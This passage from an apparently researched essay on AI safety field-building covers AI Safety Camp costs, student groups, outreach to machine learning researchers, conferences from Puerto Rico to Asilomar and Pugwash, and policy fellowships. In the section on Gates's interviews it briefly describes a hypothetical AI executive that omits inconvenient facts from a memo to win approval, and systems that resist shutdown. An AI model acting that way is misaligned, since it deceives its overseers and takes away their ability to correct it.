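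The camp almost closed in early 2024 because it couldn't raise enough money. Oliver Habryka, who had considered it for the Long-Term Future Fund, had recommended against a grant. He thought the earlier camps had been good, but he was unexcited by almost all the new research directions and leads, and would have wanted to fund only a few of the teams. Arb's results came from the fourth to sixth camps, so they can't settle whether he was right about later ones. Former participants strongly defended the camp in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. One, who worked at Apollo Research, said that four of the six people on his team had attended a camp. These accounts show that the camp reached some good researchers, but not how many it would reach under the new format.

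AI Safety Camp survived, and its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Before that edition, it estimated that it could run 35 projects for $70,000. With about four people on each, that comes to $500 a person, or some $6,300 per new researcher at Arb's rate of 7.9%. Paying stipends would have raised the budget to $300,000 for just over 150 people, and the cost per new researcher to about $25,000. Stipends would therefore be worth paying only if they made participants about four times as likely to become researchers or attracted much better people. For the twelfth camp, AI Safety Camp plans to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which may meet part of Habryka's objection.

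### Choices for an organiser

An organiser can usually be open at first and selective later. A student who turns out not to care about AI safety takes up only a seat and a meal at a reading group, but can use many hours of a mentor's time on a research project. One of the camp's organisers also defends openness at the research stage. Some of the camp's participants later got into MATS, which suggests that it helps people who wouldn't yet get into a selective programme. They may have improved at the camp or merely gained a credential, but either would have helped them.

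Whether to recruit new undergraduates or people further along depends largely on AI timelines. The Georgia Tech organisers think that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become employable, while many graduate students only have to change their research topic. They plan to put more effort into graduate students. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that giving beginners their first research experience can save them about a year, but agreed that the whole route probably takes three years or more. Given the forecasts of late 2026, that length of time favours recruiting graduate students and mid-career professionals. Bergal's team wants more Bay Area events for these professionals. First-year students are still useful to a group because they can help run it for several years.

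Online programmes reach people who can't leave a job or get to California, and they cost far less. One former camp participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, though less valuable to him. His guess is plausible, since the MATS stipend alone is $19,200, while a camp participant without a stipend costs about $500. But people stop attending online meetings more easily. Yixiong and Parv found attendance a constant problem in their online study groups and planned to meet in person, with food. An organiser could use an online course to find serious people, then pay for only those people to travel and meet in person.

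A group also has to decide whether its members should study or do research. In 2022, one of the Harvard organisers advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning first, because a badly supervised project can put students off the whole subject. AI agents now do much of the programming that a bootcamp teaches. Students still need enough technical knowledge to check an agent's work, but a group with little time might now do better to practise choosing questions and criticising results. Learning these skills requires good mentors even more than learning to program does, so a group without good mentors may help its members most by getting them into someone else's programme.

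### How failure shows

Falling attendance is the easiest failure to notice. The MIT group lost many more participants than Harvard's in autumn 2022. Its organisers suspected this was because the programme started late, had no office and had fewer friends who joined together. Many participants in both groups also left before the seventh and eighth weeks, when the reading covered the recent technical work that others liked best. The organisers could fix this by moving that material earlier.

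A group can also attract many students but fail to help them progress. The Harvard and MIT organisers admitted that they had put too much effort into beginners and offered too little to members who already knew the basics. If a group recruits well every autumn but few members go on to do research, apply for fellowships or help run it, it has become an introductory course. Counting how many of last year's members have taken a further step would reveal this better than counting applicants.

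Residential events usually look successful on the last day, when everyone is enthusiastic. Organisers should survey participants again after six months and try hard to reach those who don't reply, because people who have lost interest are the least likely to answer. They should also check how their own staff are coping, since CFAR's employees were burning out while its results still looked good.

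Some failures would count as successes in most of these records. The Harvard founders acknowledged that a student might learn about AI through the group and later help build a dangerous system. That student could still have attended every meeting, done well at a bootcamp and found an excellent job.

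## Winning over established machine learning researchers

Unlike a student, a professor who takes up AI safety brings doctoral students, a laboratory and a reputation, along with research judgement that AI systems still lack. If a professor with five doctoral students turned a fifth of the group's work towards safety, the field would gain the equivalent of about one full-time researcher, starting within months. Senior people also affect the field without joining it. Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, points out in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that academics review papers, help decide who gets funding and teach the next generation, so it matters whether they consider AI safety a reasonable subject.

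Established researchers are also harder to win over. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive of the people he talked to, though he spoke with only a handful of professors. He suggests this is because their standing depends on their current subject, they have lived through several waves of AI hype, and they had little reason to defer to a student. Many also distrusted the people recruiting them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to that felt towards someone recruiting for a religion.

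These difficulties are the main argument for starting with students. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. A clumsy approach also does less harm with a student, because it loses one possible recruit, whereas a professor's whole laboratory may be put off. Students can also influence their supervisors. Gates (2022) notes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that professors often say their graduate students guide their research.

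But new undergraduates take years to train, so doctoral students may be the best compromise. Hobbhahn found that they could follow the technical arguments and were mostly interested, but many had already committed to another research topic.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, made the best-documented attempt to discuss AI risk with mainstream machine learning researchers. In February and March 2022, Gates emailed researchers without an introduction and paid those who agreed to a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

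Most of these researchers were less established than the project's reputation suggests. Only 15 were professors of any rank, 38 were doctoral students, and the median age was 30. The results therefore show how publishing researchers respond to the arguments, but are weaker evidence of how senior ones do.

Gates began with the researcher's work and their hopes and fears about AI, then asked whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems won't optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects, and explained that researchers struggle to express such wishes mathematically. Gates also argued that these systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting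 them. In Gates's example, the AI executive needs human approval for its plans, so it leaves inconvenient facts out of its one-page memo.

| Claim | Accepted at some point | Never accepted | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI this general will exist one day | 73 | 21 | 3 |
| Systems will miss their designers' intentions, which is dangerous | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Systems will have an incentive to resist shutdown, which is dangerous | 55 | 36 | 6 |

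The table's acceptance figures are high partly because they include anyone who accepted an argument at any point. At some point, 58 people called the first argument invalid, so at least 18 both accepted and rejected it in the same conversation. Among academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments. The people who classified the answers knew the purpose of the project and did not systematically check one another's work.

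The most common objections to the first argument were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that humans have alignment problems too, and that testing would catch failures before release. Others thought that nobody would design such an objective, or that alignment needn't be perfect. People mostly objected to the second argument by saying that designers would avoid creating the incentive or that humans and other AI systems would provide oversight. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem.

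Several of these objections are predictions about how carefully companies and governments will behave. Someone who raises them can accept that a badly designed AI would be dangerous and still see no reason to work on preventing one. The project's analysts suggest telling such people how small the safety field is compared with the companies building AI, which at least addresses the belief behind the objection.

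### Changed beliefs and changed work

Five to six months later, Gates emailed the 86 participants who had not already agreed to publication of their transcripts, and 82 replied, a very high rate for a field-building survey. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15%) said it had led them to take any new action in their work. Gates had no comparison group, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper.

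About 45% of those who had accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with roughly 60% of the others, though such an effect doesn't mean that they came to agree. Perhaps the sceptics had met more ideas that were new to them. But 19% of those who had accepted the argument did something new as a result, compared with about 9% of the rest.

Interest in joining the field was a poor guide to what people did next. Gates asked 55 participants about working on alignment, usually skipping those who had rejected the arguments, and 13 were potentially interested. Eleven of those 13 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but a programme that counted expressions of interest would have reported 13 successes.

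Nearly all of the 13 had said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or better incentives. Others declined because they had different priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Hobbhahn also found, in 100 to 200 conversations ranging from short chats to invited talks, that people who agreed AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did. A doctoral student needs publications to get a postdoctoral position, and moving into a small field that many academics did not take seriously was a real risk.

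He responded by no longer trying to convince people to work on AI safety. Instead, he explained why some people do, then described options within their reach. The change also made him more willing to listen to criticism, and he learned about interpretability and robustness research he hadn't known existed.

### What researchers like to read

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and a colleague also asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

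A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman urging his fellow language researchers to engage with AI safety. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last, although both were popular among effective altruists. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

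Cotra and Carlsmith may have done badly because they argued in an unfamiliar style, because participants didn't recognise them as experts, or because they made a more disturbing claim. Readers who discussed *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* stressed the last possibility. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. But Gates's talk discusses existential risk throughout and still came near the top. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though, so their ratings of the talk may be biased.

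Reputation probably matters, but it can't explain the whole ranking. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, ranked only in the middle. One reader proposed showing researchers the same texts under different authors' names to separate the effect of the author from that of the content.

None of these ratings measures persuasion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer by asking AI experts for their views before and after a short reading. He randomly assigned each person an essay by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed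 a modest effect, though a large one looks unlikely.

### Does knowing more make researchers more concerned?

Field mainly wanted to know whether experts who know more about AI safety worry more about it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks.

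Many respondents did not know the field's basic vocabulary. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of the term, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.

Field's data only weakly support his view that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It had almost no correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and worried about the risks, so they may have produced part of the pattern. People who are already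 worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Gates found that participants who had heard of alignment were only a bit more likely to accept the first argument. Teaching researchers the vocabulary will probably make conversations easier without convincing many of them.

### Research problems and money

Gates's more receptive participants wanted a question they could work on with their existing skills. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had offered such questions in 2016. It used examples like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish sooner, and it proposed experiments that a machine learning researcher could run. Researchers could find the work worthwhile without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Hobbhahn recommends sending academics this paper or a later list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He found that they tended to ignore blog posts but took papers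 seriously, even before peer review.

Hobbhahn also chose problems to suit the person. He suggested that researchers who trained AI systems through rewards study how to design those rewards or how to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and that those who worked on neural networks study interpretability. He began with a technical problem because people took him less seriously when he began with extinction. One reader replied that avoiding the subject would leave academics thinking that AI safety is about self-driving cars. Hobbhahn answered that extinction often came up anyway after half an hour, and that he only advised against starting with it.

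This approach makes it easy for researchers to join in name only. Many academics were more interested in making their existing topic sound like AI safety than in changing it, and Hobbhahn admits he did this himself. Fosdick foresaw the same reaction to Rockefeller money in the 1930s. An outreach programme should therefore check whether a researcher's experiments have changed, as well as how the papers describe them.

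Grants address the incentives more directly. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Because FAR.AI has little capacity to evaluate proposals, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record. This favours researchers who already know someone in the field, whereas outreach is supposed to find those who don't. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, including a team at the California Institute of Technology working on detecting biological threats.

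A fellowship can also give a professor time to change direction. UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *AI and Society Fellowship* advertises a programme at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that offered professors and other scholars $25,000 to spend the summer of 2026 there and turn their research towards AI. It was meant for people who weren't yet studying AI, but a similar fellowship could suit a machine learning professor who wants to try a safety project before committing their lab to it.

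### Arkose's advice calls

Gates later founded Arkose, which turned the interviews into a service. From December 2023 its staff held individual calls with machine learning professionals, including professors and research engineers. They explained the risks from advanced AI, discussed research related to the person's own work, and suggested jobs, grants or courses. With professors, Arkose stressed that safety research could appear at leading conferences and attract funding. Gates handed the organisation to Victoria Brook and became head of community at FAR.AI.

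Arkose held calls with 311 people, 179 of whom it recruited by emailing researchers who had published conference papers. Only 2.3% of the researchers it emailed responded. But the emails reached newcomers. Arkose judged that 46% of the people on these calls had no knowledge of AI safety beforehand and another 25% knew little. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and almost everyone had just one.

About half of the participants (52%) gave feedback straight after their call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. The true figure could be higher if some who didn't reply also benefited, or lower if people were being polite. Arkose also surveyed participants six months later and reported that they had taken various concrete steps, but it kept individual cases private.

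In 2025 Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would pay for 300 to 800 calls over another year. That is $250 to $670 a call, not counting the money it already had. If one call in fifty produced an additional safety researcher, each researcher would cost about $12,500 to $33,000, close to Arb Research's estimate for AI Safety Camp. Nobody has published evidence that the rate was that high. Arkose set itself a lower bar and considered bringing a senior researcher into the field one to three months sooner a great outcome.

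Arkose closed in June 2025 because it couldn't raise the money. Several funders had said it was close to their standard, but most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed they might have worried that poor outreach would put senior people off. One commenter who knew its work regretted the closure and did not think any other organisation filled the same role. Workshops, grants and general career advice have since covered parts of that role, but nothing seems to have directly replaced the email campaign. FAR.AI planned to add specialised technical workshops in 2026, which can give invited researchers more time than a single call but don't reach thousands of strangers.

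### Why researchers became more interested

Gates, Hobbhahn and Arkose spoke with perhaps 500 to 600 people between them. That is too few conversations to directly explain the roughly hundredfold rise in safety papers at the main conferences since 2019. Safety papers' share of all papers grew fastest soon after ChatGPT's release. Field writes that ChatGPT had significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI, according to a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts.

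Most of the 21 researchers who told Gates that very general AI would never exist said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Another 73 did expect it, but only about a third of them thought it might arrive within 50 years. ChatGPT and its successors weakened these doubts far more than any conversation could. Experiments on deception and other failures in working models then provided the examples that some participants had asked for, and larger grants reduced the career risk of working on safety.

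Interest was already growing before ChatGPT, though. In October 2022, Hobbhahn wrote that these conversations had become much easier over three years. He credited more capable AI, clearer explanations of the risks, and the arrival of respected academics whose work he could point to. Field-builders can claim some credit for the last two. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation "jumpstarted" the field from 2015. A funder has an interest in saying so, but early grants probably did help ensure that researchers had problems to work on, papers to read and supervisors when they became curious. ChatGPT probably did more to make them curious.

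Many researchers have since moved from curiosity to concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys, and supporting a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to safety research. But an organiser who approaches a professor now can probably spend less time on whether AI is dangerous and more on which experiment the laboratory could run, who would fund it and where the students could publish the results.

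## Conferences and private meetings: how they work and what they produced

Calls and emails reach researchers one at a time, so each has to guess what colleagues would think of an interest in AI safety. A meeting can remove the guesswork by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Suppose a professor privately worries about advanced AI but expects her colleagues to laugh at her. If she reads a good paper on the subject, she learns only that its author agrees with her. If she hears the president of her scientific society express the same worry to a room full of her peers, she learns that she can probably raise the subject without harming her career.

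Participants also meet possible collaborators and have an occasion to write a joint statement or start a grant programme. Organisers influence the result through the guest list, confidentiality rules, the agenda and the money available afterwards. Famous guests make a statement more persuasive, but they may agree only to mild wording. Privacy helps people speak frankly but makes it harder for outsiders to check what the meeting achieved.

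### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Its first conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, according to the institute's review of 2015 (Conn, 2015).

The organisers recruited leaders of the field to invite the other attendees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. Among the guests were Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI society. Some younger researchers already working on safety, such as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, also came.

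The conference began with law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI. The session on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, came late on the second full day. Hobbhahn later recommended a similar order for conversations with academics. On both full days, the programme left more than two hours after lunch for free time and small groups on the beach. The organisers kept the press out and did not let anyone share a talk without the speaker's permission.

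The conference's main product was an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, with a longer document on research priorities. CSER, a Cambridge centre that supported the conference, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. Thousands more people signed later.

Conn writes that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. This account suggests that the meeting changed more minds than it did. Several guests had worked on AI safety for years, and a researcher could support "robust and beneficial" AI without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The letter probably did more to show outsiders what respected researchers would say in public than to change the guests' beliefs.

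The conference may have influenced one donor, Elon Musk, who gave the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason as "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was already worried about AI and had ties to the institute, so he might have given the money anyway. But the letter gave him a public justification, and the meeting brought him together with people who could spend the money. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) calls the conference the turning point in how people saw the risks of advanced AI, though MIRI staff were among the guests.

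### What the grants bought

The institute received almost 300 applications. Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…*. They would share about $7 million over three years, with $1,186,000 coming from Open Philanthropy and most of the rest from Musk. Each project would receive an average of about $63,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

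Two years later, Open Philanthropy judged the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. If the update's groups of projects don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects.

| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for growing the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for direct funding, and unlikely to have happened otherwise |
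| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| CFAR and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

Even if only the first 13 projects had any value, each would have cost about $540,000, which seems reasonable for helping to start a research field. But the judgements are rough. Daniel Dewey, who made many of them, had helped run the grant programme and had not studied the projects in depth. The institute's staff also read the review before publication.

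Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight projects would not have been funded without its money, though some might have been if every grant had been smaller. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also sat on the selection panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four were funded largely because of him, which suggests that one knowledgeable reviewer can matter about as much as an extra million dollars.

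The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, but Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research. Open Philanthropy also found that the letter had, at no cost, helped prompt an official at the US National Science Foundation to contact Russell, who argued for similar language in one of the foundation's own calls for proposals.

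The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is also linked to the meeting. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and a third, Amodei, had judged the grants. All three were already interested in the subject and might have written it anyway. Most plausibly, the conference brought forward, perhaps by a year or two, money and respectability that Bostrom, Russell and others were already building up.

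### Asilomar and its principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The conference lasted two and a half days and followed a two-day workshop for grant recipients. The institute published only the talks whose speakers agreed. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* says more than 100 people attended.

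The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a view of how to manage the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they took ideas from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles and revised it after surveying the guests. Small groups then rewrote the principles at the conference, sometimes producing several competing versions. In a final survey, at least 90% of participants supported each of 23 principles. Gizmodo described the discussions as often contentious.

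The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Signatories include Musk, Stephen Hawking and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Five of the principles cover research, thirteen cover ethics and values, and five cover longer-term issues such as AI that improves itself.

A 90% threshold favours wording that almost nobody can object to. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", but it doesn't specify the standards or who would check them. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, called the principles "Motherhood and Apple Pie". Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*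 that the principles were ambiguous, so the public would have to trust technology elites to interpret them. Signatories also disagreed about the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, accepted the one against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but thought it implied an immediate danger that distracted from job losses and terrorism.

The Asilomar principles influenced other documents. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical study, say the principles helped set the agenda for later statements of AI ethics. California's legislature endorsed all 23 in a resolution (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). Such a resolution expresses an opinion and doesn't bind any company.

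Blue and Hogan argue that the process excluded the public, promoted concern for the distant future and helped industry control the rules. The first criticism is fair, because the conference was by invitation only. Their evidence for the other two is weaker. They say that sessions discussed ways to circumvent regulation, but the session description they quote is about how to update laws to keep pace with AI. They also put attendance at over 1,000, which looks like a mistake.

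Their comparison with the 1975 meeting is more useful. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' recommendations from that meeting into guidelines for the research it funded, so laboratories had a financial reason to follow them. The AI principles had no such backing. Stilgoe adds in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that even in 1975 the scientists set the agenda for the rules that would govern them. Participants at a follow-up meeting 25 years later concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves, an objection that applies at least as strongly to AI.

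Another group met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. More than 100 experts took part, but *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) presents principles that the conference secretariat adopted after the discussions. This means organisers don't have to seek near-unanimity, but readers can't tell how many of the experts agree with the principles.

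### The Pugwash conferences

Scientists used private meetings to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons long before anyone tried them for AI. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The Pugwash conferences continued, and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder, Joseph Rotblat.

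As part of its support for research on the history of philanthropy, Open Philanthropy funded Rubinson (2019), *Pugwash literature review*, which covers what historians had written about the Pugwash conferences. Karnofsky (2019) summarizes the review in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* and finds a fairly strong case that the conferences influenced politics. Historians link them to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited anti-ballistic missiles, and some people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. The American branch ran on very little money. It estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, or about $500,000 in 2019 terms, and usually managed on half as much.

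Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, rate the results less highly, calling Pugwash's impact on world politics "modest". Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests the claim about the 1972 treaty step by step, drawing mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's work. American scientists had come to believe that defences against nuclear missiles would make war more likely. They expected an opponent to build more warheads to overwhelm the defences. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

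There is good evidence that the Americans persuaded some Soviet scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Those smaller meetings were crucial, but they depended on relationships that began at the conferences. The Americans brought the idea with them, so it doesn't seem to have originated at Pugwash.

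There is much less evidence about what happened next. Soviet scientists had access to their leaders, but secrecy has left few records of their advice. The leaders may already have decided that the missiles wouldn't work, in which case they lost little by giving them up. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's explanation, that the scientists' concerns were crucial. She still calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy, which one reader pointed out is in tension with her uncertainty about its cause. She chose the case because it looked like a major success, so a typical series of meetings probably achieves much less.

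Pugwash also shows how a sponsor can damage a meeting's reputation. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which exposed the scientists to attacks from anticommunists. The scientists also disliked his love of publicity. When they rejected his sponsorship, they struggled to replace his money.

Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) reports that the organisers described the meetings as private but not secret. Privacy allowed Soviet scientists to speak more freely, but it is also one reason historians find the influence of Pugwash hard to judge. The conferences continue under new leadership. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* (2025) describes a two-year grant for work that now includes threats from advanced technologies.

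### Later meetings on AI safety

Organisers have since tried several formats, the cheapest of which is to go to conferences that researchers already attend. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a booth at ICML. According to Conn, one of its staff spoke with hundreds of researchers there. Steinhardt used some of the Puerto Rico grant money for a workshop at ICML in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Others have held socials at NeurIPS, and evaluators have tried to estimate their cost-effectiveness. Now that the main conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year, such events are probably more useful for introducing people to each other than for making the subject respectable.

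FAR.AI's alignment workshops, which began in 2023, bring together invited academics and company researchers for a day or two, often just before a large machine learning conference in the same city. FAR.AI publishes recordings of many of the talks, so people who weren't invited can watch them. The recordings don't show whether attendees changed research topics or found collaborators.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash most closely. They also began in 2023, and they bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together, whereas nobody on the Puerto Rico programme represented a Chinese institution. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Further meetings followed in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.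 The Beijing statement is more specific than most of the Asilomar principles, but as with the missile treaty, the scientists' influence depends on whether they can persuade their own governments.

The Curve, a conference held in Berkeley since 2024, invites people who disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether governments should regulate it. Its best-documented result was a public quarrel in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech he had given there about his fear of AI, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Private conversations at the event may have gone better, but there is little record of them.

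The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which is also trying to become a professional body, takes submissions from researchers and covers both safety and ethics. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, published a call to action for lawmakers and academics, and met there again in February 2026. An open call can reach people the organisers would not have thought to invite, and covering both subjects may improve relations between safety and ethics researchers, who often distrust each other.

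Researchers have also used government summits to get scientific advice to ministers. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio went on to chair. Its authors published full editions shortly before the summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The report gives them a regular official audience, though no government has to act on its findings.

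### Did access to company leaders bring restraint?

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference put company founders on the committee, partly because they would decide how to build advanced AI. Two of the guests, Musk and Sutskever, helped found OpenAI later that year. Under the Asilomar principles of January 2017, developers should cooperate on safety rather than race.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which thought that companies were not taking enough care, published an open letter asking them to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with appropriate care. No leading company paused. That year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (quoted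 in a California State Assembly analysis). The statement did not commit them to any specific action, and they continued to train more powerful models.

The institute has since changed its approach. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In February 2026 Tegmark said that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called for laws. His institute did more than most to build friendly relations with company leaders, so its change of approach is good evidence that such relations did not bring the restraint it had hoped for.

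Meeting safety researchers at these events may still have led executives to hire more of them or test their models more carefully, though nobody knows how the companies would have behaved otherwise. But the companies also benefited, since an executive who signs a set of principles looks responsible whether or not the company changes anything.

An organiser who wants restraint could ask company guests for promises that outsiders can check, such as letting independent testers examine each new model before its release. The organiser could then publish which companies agreed. Some executives would refuse to come. The event would be less prestigious without them, but the other guests would learn how much voluntary cooperation to expect.

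## Bringing people into government and policy work

People who want to work on AI policy need a minister, a member of Congress or an agency to take them on, whereas an AI safety researcher can start with a laptop and publish her findings. These employers care about discretion and political fit as well as knowledge, and some posts require citizenship or a security clearance. Much of what makes an official useful, such as knowing who can block a bill, takes years to learn. A funder can speed up entry by paying someone's salary in a public office, but this means a private donor is paying people who help write public rules.

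Public offices do need the help. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites figures showing that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. Congress also closed its own technology research office in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for rebuilding it.

### Ways into policy

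Research fellowships are the easiest first step, because no government has to approve the fellows. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one held in Washington from June to August, in which people from various professions each did a research project on AI governance with an expert supervisor. ERA, in Cambridge, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy run similar fellowships, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe.

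Former fellows often look for work at think tanks, and in Washington those jobs can lead to government posts. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and later became head of RAND.

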